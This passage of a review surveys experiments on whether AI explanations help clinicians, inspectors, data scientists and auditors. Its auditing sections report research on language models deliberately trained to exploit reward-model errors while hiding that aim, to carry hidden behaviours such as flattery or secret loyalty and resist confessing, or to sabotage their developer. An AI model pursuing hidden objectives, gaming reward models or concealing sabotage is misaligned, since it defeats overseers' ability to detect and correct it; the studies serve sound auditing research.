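| Biased model and explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

This design does isolate the explanation, because the two groups differed only in whether they saw one, although it had no placebo arm.

With the ordinary model, the whole system produced the 4.4-point gain, and the explanations account for only 1.5 points of it. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a 95% interval of about −2 to +5 points for that 1.5-point difference, so the explanations may have helped a little or not at all.

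With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, with an interval from −2.7 to +7.2. The best estimate is therefore that the explanations reversed a fifth of the accuracy loss the model caused. They could have reversed more than half of it, but full protection is very unlikely, because even at the top of the interval clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than without any AI.

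The biased model also did much more harm than the ordinary model did good. On these estimates, clinicians who saw predictions without explanations would be better off with no AI at all if more than about 20% of the predictions came from the biased model. With explanations, that threshold would rise to about 33%. If the estimates are right, explanations help, but not nearly enough to make the bias acceptable.

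An explanation helps here only if a clinician looks at it, recognises that the model is relying on something irrelevant, and gives the prediction less weight. The accuracy figures can't show which of these steps failed. The trial made these steps hard partly because the participants treat patients on hospital wards and most don't specialise in reading X-rays. A radiologist might have noticed more. Participants also saw only three predictions from the biased model. A systematic bias looks like any other mistake in a single case, and people may need to see many cases before they notice what the mistakes have in common.

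### Explanations for a choice of treatment

Treatment decisions are harder to score than the diagnoses clinicians made in the Jabbour trial, because good doctors often disagree about treatment. For *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked five experts in psychiatric drugs to rate 24 antidepressants for each of five invented patients. A clinician's choice scored 1 if the experts considered it among the best, 0.5 if fair and 0 if poor.

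The 220 participants, 195 of them psychiatrists, each made 17 decisions, five of them without a recommendation. Jacobs and colleagues wrote the recommendations for the other 12 themselves and made a third of them incorrect. They presented the recommendations under four conditions: no explanation, a placebo explanation, a list of four relevant facts from the patient's history, and expert rules of thumb, such as preferring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. The placebo stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes.

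| Explanation | Average score with a correct recommendation | Average score with an incorrect recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts about the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The average score was 0.357 without a recommendation and 0.356 across all the recommendations. Anyone who always followed the recommendations would have scored 0.667. Incorrect recommendations lowered scores, and correct ones barely raised them.

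Jacobs and colleagues emphasise that clinicians did significantly worse than baseline when an incorrect recommendation came with facts about the patient. But this comparison combines the harm from the recommendation with the harm from the explanation. The score fell from 0.357 to 0.298 with an incorrect recommendation alone, and adding the facts lowered it by only another 0.036. A rough 95% interval for that further change runs from a fall of 0.10 to a rise of 0.03, and Jacobs and colleagues found no significant differences between the four conditions. Their result is good evidence that wrong advice misleads clinicians and that these explanations don't reliably prevent it, but much weaker evidence that explanations add to the harm.

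The experiment also gave explanations little chance to affect decisions, because most participants seem to have ignored the recommendations. Those who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those not at all familiar with it. Jacobs and colleagues told participants that every recommendation came from a different model, to stop them forming a view of the AI's overall accuracy. This made the cases easier to compare but also removed any reason to learn when to trust the advice.

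Intensive-care decisions may have no agreed correct answer to score against. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) studied how 86 intensive-care doctors dosed intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. The doctors prescribed under four conditions: patient data alone, data with the doses other doctors had given similar patients, data with an AI's suggested doses, and data with the AI's suggestion and an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could measure how much each kind of information changed the prescribed doses.

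The AI's suggestion alone shifted the doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 ml per hour, and the suggestion with an explanation shifted them by 85. The average shift in vasopressor dose was the same with and without an explanation. The explanations therefore had little or no extra influence on dose size. They didn't slow the doctors down either, since each case took about 80 seconds in every condition.

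The trial isolates the effect of the explanation, but it measures how much doctors' decisions shift, not whether they improve. If explanations had led doctors to follow good suggestions more closely and bad ones less, the average shift might have stayed the same. Detecting this would have required knowing which suggestions were good.

The explanation also left out much of what a doctor would want to know. The AI sorts patients into 750 groups and suggests a dose for each group. The explanation listed the five features that best matched the patient to the group, which supports placing the patient there but doesn't explain why the dose is right for that group. Some doctors said the listed features didn't seem physiologically plausible.

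### Accuracy, confidence and trust in skin cancer diagnosis

A tool could also fail because its explanations don't use doctors' concepts. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tried to avoid this by having 14 dermatologists mark and name the diagnostic features in 3,611 images of skin lesions, and training a model on these annotations. The model explained its diagnoses in the same terms, naming features such as "grey patterns" and outlining where it found them.

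In the trial by Chanda and colleagues, 116 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and an explanation. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that a clinician identified correctly. It rose from 66.2% without AI to 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis, and then to 73.2% with explanations. The second increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.34).

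Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the AI both rose significantly when they saw explanations, by a reported 12% and 18% respectively. The average scores in the paper imply smaller increases of roughly 3.5% each, from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence and from about 6.7 to 7.0 for trust. Chanda and colleagues apparently calculated a percentage change for each image and averaged the results. This exaggerates increases, because a change from 2 to 4 counts as +100% while a change from 4 to 2 counts as only −50%.

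There is little sign that clinicians placed the extra trust mainly in the AI's correct answers, where it would be useful. They trusted the AI equally whether it reported high or low certainty. With explanations, their agreement with the AI rose from 77.1% to 79.5% across all images, and from 63.0% to 67.9% on the images where it was wrong. The second increase suggests over-reliance, though it could be due to chance, since its interval runs from −1.2 to +10.9 points. Judged only by confidence and trust, the explanations would have looked successful.

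A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find an improvement in accuracy. In this study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images with help from a better version of the model. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations as well (p = 0.013). A gain of 2.8 points on 16 images is roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists.

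An effect of one or two points would fit both results. Calculated from the p-values, the plausible range for the effect is about −1 to +3 points in the 2024 trial and about +0.5 to +5 in the 2025 trial. Neither trial completely isolates the effect of the explanation, because clinicians always saw the AI's diagnosis first and the explanation later. In the follow-up, the dermatologists also rediagnosed the same images, so practice or a tendency to repeat their first answer could have affected the result, as in the experiments with students.

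A trial with brain scans had similar results. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research on medical images, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans under three conditions in a fixed order. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps. The predictions improved accuracy significantly, but adding heatmaps brought no significant further improvement.

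### Faulty circuit boards and lung lesions

The clearest positive result comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In its two experiments, every participant saw an AI's score from 0 to 100, and a random half also saw a heatmap explaining it. This design isolates the effect of the explanation, but neither experiment included a group working without AI or a group shown a placebo heatmap.

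In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. The interface was modelled on the one they used at work, and they had a realistic time limit and a picture of a faultless board for comparison. The heatmap showed where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. In the second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained one.

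| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The gains in balanced accuracy were 7.7 and 4.7 points, both significant, and the heatmaps didn't slow either group. Workers and radiologists who saw heatmaps followed more of the correct predictions. Workers also overruled more of the wrong ones, while radiologists overruled slightly fewer.

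The AI's scores imply that it was wrong on only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. Workers with heatmaps therefore got about ten more boards right by following the AI when it was correct, but only half a board more by overruling it when it was wrong. Radiologists with heatmaps got about four more X-rays right when the AI was correct and about a third of an X-ray fewer right when it was wrong. In both experiments, nearly all the benefit came from agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right.

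Agreeing with the AI more often helps a lot when the AI is right on 90% or 97.5% of cases, but not when it is systematically wrong. This largely explains why Senoner and colleagues found a clear benefit while Jabbour and colleagues found so little protection against a biased model. The radiologists' results are consistent with both findings.

Still, the other trials also included correct advice, and explanations did little to make people follow it. The explanations in the factory task were easier to check. If the heatmap highlights a spot on a circuit board, the worker can compare that spot with the faultless board and see whether a component is missing. A psychiatrist can confirm that a patient has the four listed characteristics, but this doesn't establish that the recommended drug is the best one. The intensive-care doctors had the same difficulty with their list of features.

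An experiment with lay people supports this interpretation. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task on Mechanical Turk, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as for the workers. If the heatmaps had helped mainly by letting experts compare the AI's reasoning with their own knowledge, lay people should have gained much less. The heatmaps seem to have helped more by showing people where the fault was, which is useful even to someone who learns nothing about how the AI reached its score.

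A visual task alone doesn't ensure a large gain from explanations, since the dermatologists and neurosurgeons also worked with images and their gains were small or uncertain. The AI's outline makes a suspicious region of skin easy to find, but the clinician still has to decide whether the pattern there means cancer. Finding a lung lesion probably settles more of the decision than finding a mole and less than finding a missing component, and the radiologists' gain likewise seems to fall between those of the dermatologists and the factory inspectors.

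The design of the comparison arm may also have contributed to the gain. Workers who saw only the score had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, compared with 95.6% for the AI. The score was awkward to use, because anything under 90 out of 100 was supposed to suggest a defect, and nobody told the workers how accurate the AI was. Some may have overruled it because a score of 85 looks reassuring. A plain label of "probably defective" might have produced part of the same gain, but no arm tested this. But explanations don't necessarily close a gap between people and the AI. The clinicians in Jacobs and colleagues' study fell much further short of the recommendations they saw, and explanations made no difference.

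### Explanations written by language models

The explanations in these trials were heatmaps, lists of features or short fixed texts. A language model usually gives its answer and its reasons in the same reply, so an experimenter has to remove the reasons to create a trial arm that sees only the answer. Without that arm, the trial tests the whole reply, as the anaesthesia study tested the whole system.

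In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment* (2025), 50 US physicians in general practice and related specialties watched a video of a patient with chest pain, proposed how to manage the case, and then interacted with an AI system that gives clinical recommendations. The experimenters randomised whether the patient was a white man or a Black woman, and compared the physicians' decisions before and after the advice. This design can test whether advice changes decisions and whether a patient's race and sex affect them, but it can't show what any reasons given with the advice contributed.

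### What vignettes leave out

A wrong answer in a vignette harms nobody, which could have affected the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment. Their entire gain from heatmaps came from fewer false alarms. They reported a lesion in about 32% of the healthy X-rays without heatmaps and about 23% with them. In a hospital, a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary CT scan. The radiologists' pay in the experiment also didn't depend on their performance. If they are more careful at work, heatmaps have fewer false alarms to prevent.

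Vignettes also tend to remove time pressure. The doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' study could give each prescription their full attention, while a doctor on a busy ward might skip the explanation or accept the AI's suggestion to save time. The factory experiment, however, kept the time pressure, with a limit of about ten seconds per image that matched real conditions.

Doctors at work can also ask each other for help, which Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) allowed for in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They built a simulated intensive-care room with a mannequin, a monitor, paper charts and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each of 38 physicians examined six patients with sepsis, prescribed fluid and vasopressors, and then saw an AI's recommendation with four kinds of explanation. Before seeing the recommendation, physicians wanted a second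 opinion in 40% of cases. A vignette in which they must decide alone therefore leaves out a large part of how they normally avoid mistakes.

Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. Physicians said they would stop 83% of these, compared with 29% of the safe ones, and would either stop or seek a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones. This looks much better than the results with Jabbour and colleagues' biased model, but the explanations don't seem to be the reason. Eye tracking of 19 of the physicians showed that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but no more at the explanations for unsafe recommendations than at those for safe ones. Every physician saw explanations, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without them.

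The physicians may have done well because the errors were easy to recognise. Festor and colleagues defined an unsafe recommendation as an extreme dose, and acknowledge that this may make physicians seem better at stopping bad advice than they are. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. The physicians had also written down their own dose before they saw the AI's, which gave them something to compare it with. A doctor who sees a slightly wrong dose before choosing their own might not object to it.

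Even a realistic simulation differs from clinical practice. The physicians in the simulation had no time limit and knew the patient was a mannequin. Nagendran and colleagues point out that doctors in vignettes can't watch a patient over time and learn how a treatment is working. In a real case, the patient's response to the first dose might reveal that a suggestion was bad more quickly than any explanation would.

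Vignettes could make explanations look less useful than they are, because whoever writes a vignette has already picked out the relevant facts. Jacobs and colleagues' vignettes, for example, contained one relevant reason to avoid certain drugs, one irrelevant reason and one drug that had already failed. In a real medical record, the relevant fact might be buried in years of notes, and an explanation that pointed the doctor to it would be more valuable.

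Vignettes also exaggerate how often the AI is wrong, because experimenters need enough errors to measure how people respond to them. In Jacobs and colleagues' study, a third of the AI's recommendations were incorrect, and in Jabbour and colleagues' trial, half of the AI predictions came from a biased model. Clinicians who use a good system for months may see an error only occasionally, and may have stopped checking after many correct outputs. None of these trials lasted long enough to show whether clinicians would still be reading the explanations at that point.

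## Experiments on finding faults in models and learning from them

Engineers and auditors judge a whole model and can examine as many cases as they like, while radiologists and fraud analysts decide one case at a time. Engineers and auditors should therefore be more likely to notice a systematic fault than the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial, where heatmaps did little to protect against a biased model. To test this, experimenters build a model with a known fault and record whether people find it.

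### Dogs on matching backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. They recruited participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported past experience with machine learning. Participants saw photographs of dogs with a classifier's breed predictions and heatmaps, then rated whether the classifier was ready to sell on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

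The experimenters compared a sound classifier with three problem cases: a classifier trained on random labels, one with a scrambled last layer, and the sound classifier given breeds it had never learned. These problems produce visibly wrong answers. Participants rejected the models in these cases, and most cited the models' wrong answers as their reason, not the heatmaps.

The remaining fault was less obvious. In the training photographs for one classifier, each breed always appeared against the same background, such as snow for Great Pyrenees and a canyon for beagles. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so the classifier could answer correctly without looking at the dog. The average ratings depended heavily on which heatmap people saw:

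| Heatmap method | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.8 | 3.1 |

With plain gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, participants rated the faulty model much lower than the sound one. With integrated gradients, they rated it slightly higher. Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that even with the better methods, participants did not reject this model as firmly as the others, and some would still have sold it. Most participants said that the heatmap did not highlight what they expected, so many of them apparently saw the problem but were unsure how to interpret it.

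No group saw the answers without heatmaps, so some of the suspicion may have come from the photographs themselves, which show every beagle in a canyon.

A computed test gave the opposite ranking. For a similar model that distinguished birds from dogs by their backgrounds, the researchers compared each heatmap with a reference map of the weight on the background. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Integrated gradients scored 0.85, slightly higher than the two methods that helped people more, which both scored 0.83. The two tests used different models, so the comparison isn't strict, but these scores gave no indication that integrated gradients would be the least useful to the testers.

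### A cue that nobody mentioned

People might naturally suspect an image's background, but few would think of a metal token or a hospital tag before seeing one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore told only some participants that a model might rely on a spurious cue, meaning one with no real connection to the right answer.

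The 200 participants again rated dog classifiers from 1 to 5. About half had trained a model before. Besides SmoothGrad, the experiment tested TCAV, the method behind the example of zebras and stripes, and a ranking of the training images that most influenced an answer. This time there was also a control group that saw only the model's answers. The median ratings were:

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
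|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were warned and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, all three explanations made people less confident in it, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The paper marks these results as statistically significant. But people who saw influential training images gave the sound model the same rating, so the images seem to have made them more doubtful in general without helping them tell the models apart.

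This is partly because of how the methods work. A TCAV user has to choose a concept and collect images of it, so they won't test for a hospital tag they have never thought about. Heatmaps and the training images can reveal the tag only if the user happens to ask about an image that contains one. All of these methods can help someone check for a fault they suspect, but are much less likely to lead them to one they don't.

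They are not very reliable for checking suspicions either. In a computed experiment, Adebayo and colleagues pasted a hospital tag onto the X-rays of all children in one age group and trained a model to estimate age group from the images. They confirmed that it relied on the tag by adding the tag to other X-rays and measuring how often the answer changed to the tagged group. If $f$ is the model and $j$ the tagged group, this score is

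$$S=P\bigl(f(x\text{ with tag})=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\bigr)$$

They counted a model as faulty if $S$ was above 0.85 and as sound if it was below 0.1. They then measured how closely each heatmap resembled one that highlighted only the tag. On the X-rays, four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the faulty model and 0.46 to 0.61 for the sound one, which ignored the tag. On dog photographs, they scored 0.71 to 0.88 for the faulty model and 0.73 to 0.81 for the sound one, so a highlighted tag there was almost no evidence that the model used it.

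An engineer who suspects the tag could also calculate $S$ without an explanation, just by pasting the tag onto some images and running the model again. The result is easier to interpret than a heatmap. Explanations would be most valuable for suggesting a cue nobody had thought of, which is where they did worst in this experiment.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. It evaluates them by comparing explanations from models with and without the fault. If the explanations differ, they contain some information about the fault. But an engineer usually has only one model and would have to notice the problem without a sound one to compare it with.

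### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied people who built models for a living, unlike many of the participants in these experiments. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. Then they planted such problems in census data and trained a model to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists explored the data and the model in an interactive notebook, a standard programming tool. Five had SHAP plots, and six had plots of a GAM, a model in which each feature has a separate effect that can be drawn as a curve.

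| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| The average age, 38, replaced the real age of 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| The data used three names for the same type of employer | 1 of 11 |
| Two features recorded the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary ranges replaced the exact number of working hours | 3 of 11 |
| The data came from 1994 and might no longer apply | 10 of 11 |
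| Twenty misclassified people were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

The scoring was generous, since any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing a problem. Participants hardly needed the tools to notice the two problems that most of them caught. For the first, the experimenters asked outright whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today. The average participant noticed one of the other four problems.

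The participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One saw that the age of 38 had the strongest positive effect on income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The plot was accurate and showed the fault clearly, but this person took the fault for a fact about incomes. Chen and colleagues' simulated users later detected the same fault every time with SHAP or GAM, but they had learned from labelled examples that a spike means faulty data. A data scientist has to think of that explanation and prefer it to the many other possible reasons why 38-year-olds might earn more.

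The study can't show whether the tools helped, because every participant used them. A simple chart of ages might have revealed the spike just as well, and participants would perhaps have been less inclined to believe it.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw the normal plots. The rest saw plots with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important and vice versa. This group resembles the placebo arm in the fraud experiment, except that its plots were systematically wrong instead of random.

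People who saw the rearranged plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they paid some attention to the content. But they rated the explanations just as reasonable and the model just as ready for use. Across the whole survey, about two thirds leaned towards deploying it. When asked what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant, only 5.6% answered accurately, and more than half did not understand them at all.

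Respondents who had worked with machine learning for longer were more reluctant to deploy the model. Respondents who saw GAM plots read them more accurately than those who saw SHAP plots. Training and better design might therefore solve part of the problem. The survey may understate what data scientists would notice at work, because respondents could not explore the data themselves.

### An auditing game with a language model

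Faults in a language model can be harder to find because a fault may be a tendency that appears only in certain conversations, and there may be no wrong answer to count. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with an auditing game, in which one team trains a model with a hidden problem and other people try to uncover it.

The hidden problem was an aim to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues trained the model on documents about supposed errors in these programs, then trained it to exploit some of the errors and to keep its aim secret. The model also exploited errors that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to exploit particular errors.

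Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. Their methods included examining features with sparse autoencoders, searching the training data, and trying prompts designed to make the model reveal the aim. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find it.

This shows that skilled people with enough access can find a hidden aim, but not how much the sparse autoencoders contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data. Someone who searches that data and finds many documents about errors in reward models has a strong clue without looking inside the model. The teams also consisted of different people, and only one had restricted access. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there would still be a one in four chance of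 it being the team with restricted access.

To isolate the effect of the autoencoders, the experimenters would have needed to give several teams the weights and training data, and only half of them autoencoders. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), this is difficult because auditors vary in skill and finding enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. A person also cannot play the same game twice, because they would already know the answer. In the fraud experiments, the same three analysts could work in every arm because each transaction was a new problem. In an auditing game, the problem is the whole model, so a similar design would require many different models.

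### Automated auditors

Anthropic therefore replaced the people with agents, which are language models that can use tools and work through a long task by themselves. An agent can play the same game many times with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers can add or remove one tool and compare success rates.

In the game by Marks and colleagues, a single agent succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. The researchers report that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning.

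This is better evidence for the tools than the original game provided, but it comes from a single model. The researchers had used the same game to develop the agent, so the success rates may be too optimistic. They also warn against drawing firm conclusions about which tools would help people, partly because the agent sometimes loses track of what it has done during a long investigation, which a person is less likely to do.

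In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) addressed the shortage of models by training 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, they trained two versions on example conversations and two on documents that described it. One version in each pair then had milder training against confessing, and the other had stronger training.

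An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Every set let it chat with the model, and most added one other tool. At the end of each investigation, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Allowing ten guesses is lenient, but the rule was the same for every set of tools. Comparing the success rate for each tool with the rate for chat alone shows how much the tool adds.

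With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. A helper program wrote many varied prompts, and the model continued them outside its usual chat format, where it might accidentally reveal something. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone, so the improvement evidently came from the number and variety of the prompts.

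Tools that use the model's internal activity were less successful. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had only the milder training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. One method, which altered the model's internal activity and was meant to make it more honest, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

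The difference between documents and conversations may partly explain why Anthropic had found interpretability tools so important, because the model in the earlier game had also learned about reward models from documents. If documents leave clearer traces inside a model than conversations do, success in that game may be weak evidence that the tools would work on a real model that learned a bad behaviour in some other way.

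Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful evidence when tested separately but didn't help the agent. The agent used them too little, could not pick out the relevant part of the output, or failed to turn the evidence into a correct guess. The data scientists who accepted the spike at 38 had a similar problem. Scoring only the tool's output would not reveal the problem in either case.

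The experimental setup limits what can be concluded from the poor result for sparse autoencoders. The investigator agent received features from 50 fixed, general prompts and could not apply the autoencoder to a conversation that had made it suspicious. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable model might have made better use of the features. But the same agent used the other tools, and some of them helped it a great deal.

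People can also work with an agent. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), one person with an automated auditor correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This is evidence that the combination works, at least against models that don't try to hide what they are doing. The test compared models, not tools, so it doesn't show how much any single tool contributed.

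### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

An audit is a long task in which many things can go wrong. Researchers have also tested sparse autoencoders on narrower jobs with a clear measure of success, such as detecting harmful requests to a language model. The usual competitor is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity $x$. It learns one weight for each number in $x$ and estimates the probability that a request is harmful as

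$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

A researcher can instead train the same kind of classifier on the autoencoder's features $h$. If the autoencoder has separated the activity into meaningful units, this classifier might work better on requests unlike those in the training data, because it could use a feature for harmful intent rather than superficial patterns.

In a 2025 report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this and found that the autoencoders did worse than linear probes. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The decision is striking because it followed from performance on a task rather than from the reconstruction or label scores researchers usually use to compare autoencoders.

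Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoders on more tasks, including finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data. The autoencoders seemed promising at first, but simple methods achieved similar results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say they repeatedly found an apparent advantage, then saw it disappear when they looked harder for a good alternative. They had hoped the autoencoders would do better, so they are unlikely to have been biased against them. A strong baseline serves the same purpose in these tests as the arm without explanations in a user study.

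These results don't rule out other uses. A linear probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is supposed to detect, so its users must already know what to look for. An autoencoder produces its features without labels, so it might help users who don't know. This is again the problem of the unknown cue, and AuditBench tested for this benefit and found little.

### Realistic tasks without people

The automated audits and the comparisons with probes do not fit the three levels of Doshi-Velez and Kim. The levels combine two separate questions, whether people take part and whether the task is realistic, and the scheme has no name for one of the four possible combinations:

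| | Realistic task | Simplified task or formal measure |
|---|---|---|
| **With people** | Application-grounded | Human-grounded |
| **Without people** | No name (automated audits, harm detection) | Functionally-grounded |

In 2017, this gap hardly mattered because no program could investigate a model by itself. It matters more now that automated auditors do some of the real auditing, as in Anthropic's published safety assessments of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a company deciding which tools to give such an agent, AuditBench comes close to an application-grounded test, since the agent is the user. The same is true of testing a harm detector that runs automatically. The detector can work without anyone understanding its features, so its success is not evidence that people would understand them.

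An agent only simulates a human auditor, although its task is much more realistic than that of the programs used by Chen and colleagues. Its results could overstate how much a tool would help people, because an agent can read thousands of feature labels and might benefit from a tool that would overwhelm a person. They could also understate it, because a person might recognise the significance of one odd feature that the agent passes over. Nobody has yet run the same audits with enough people to find out how well human and agent results agree.

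All of these experiments, with or without human participants, also use artificial faults. A behaviour that researchers trained into a model in one step may be easier to find than one that emerged gradually from ordinary training, or it may leave different traces.

### Teaching chess grandmasters

An expert might also want to learn from a model that has no particular fault. AlphaZero became far stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it may use concepts that people have never discovered. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method to extract such concepts from the network and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

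The explanation of each concept was a set of chess positions in which it matters, instead of a description in words. The four grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some of these positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally attempted new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

This is a demanding test of interpretability because the participants were among the best players in the world, the task was close to their real work, and they had to apply what they had learned to new positions. Over-reliance, which complicates many experiments with AI advice, cannot easily explain the result, because the players had no AI to follow in the final positions.

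However, the study had no control group, so the improvement may not be due to the concepts. The players could have got used to the format, or the final positions could have been easier for them. They may also have learned something less specific, such as that the natural-looking move was usually wrong in this experiment. A good comparison would be a group that studied AlphaZero's moves in the same number of positions, chosen without regard to any concept. If those players improved just as much, the benefit would come from practice with AlphaZero's moves rather than from the extracted concepts.

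Four grandmasters are too few to divide into groups, but each could have served as their own control. The experimenters could have tested every player on all the concepts, taught each player only half of them, and varied which half. A larger improvement on the concepts a player had studied would be good evidence that the teaching worked. Unlike the auditing game, this design doesn't require a new model for every attempt, because learning one chess concept doesn't necessarily reveal the next.

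Even then, the experiment would measure whether players find the moves AlphaZero prefers in positions that the researchers selected. In a real game, a grandmaster would have to recognise when a concept applies without being told, and then play the following moves well enough against an opponent to benefit from it.

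## Observation of explanations in deployed systems

In the experiments described so far, a researcher showed someone an explanation. At work, people may never open the explanation, or they may follow the AI for reasons unrelated to understanding it, so field researchers watch people do their jobs and interview them afterwards. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), researchers sat in on meetings at a child welfare agency, then interviewed 20 staff members so they could ask about particular frustrations they had seen.

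### Who used explanations inside organisations

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanations. The other 30 or so came from organisations that were mostly members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice for AI.

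Organisations that used explanations mostly gave them to the engineers who had built the model, to help them debug it. One company wanted to recognise drivers' facial expressions on video, but its detector for raised cheeks turned out to rely on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. This was a real fault, unlike the planted ones in the experiments. But the engineers could study the heatmap explanations only one video at a time, and had no way to summarise them across 100 million frames.

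Some organisations wanted to show explanations to the people affected by a decision but ran into practical problems. An insurer hoped to tell drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, but the calculation took too long and mostly picked out a few unusual drivers who influenced everybody's premium. Other explanations contradicted what the organisations' experts believed, or risked revealing private data.

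Loan officers had access to explanations at the lenders that one company advised. But in the procedure Bhatt and colleagues describe, the company generated the explanations only after decision-makers had checked the model's outputs and decided whether to override them. This was too late for the explanations to improve a decision, though they could help to justify it.

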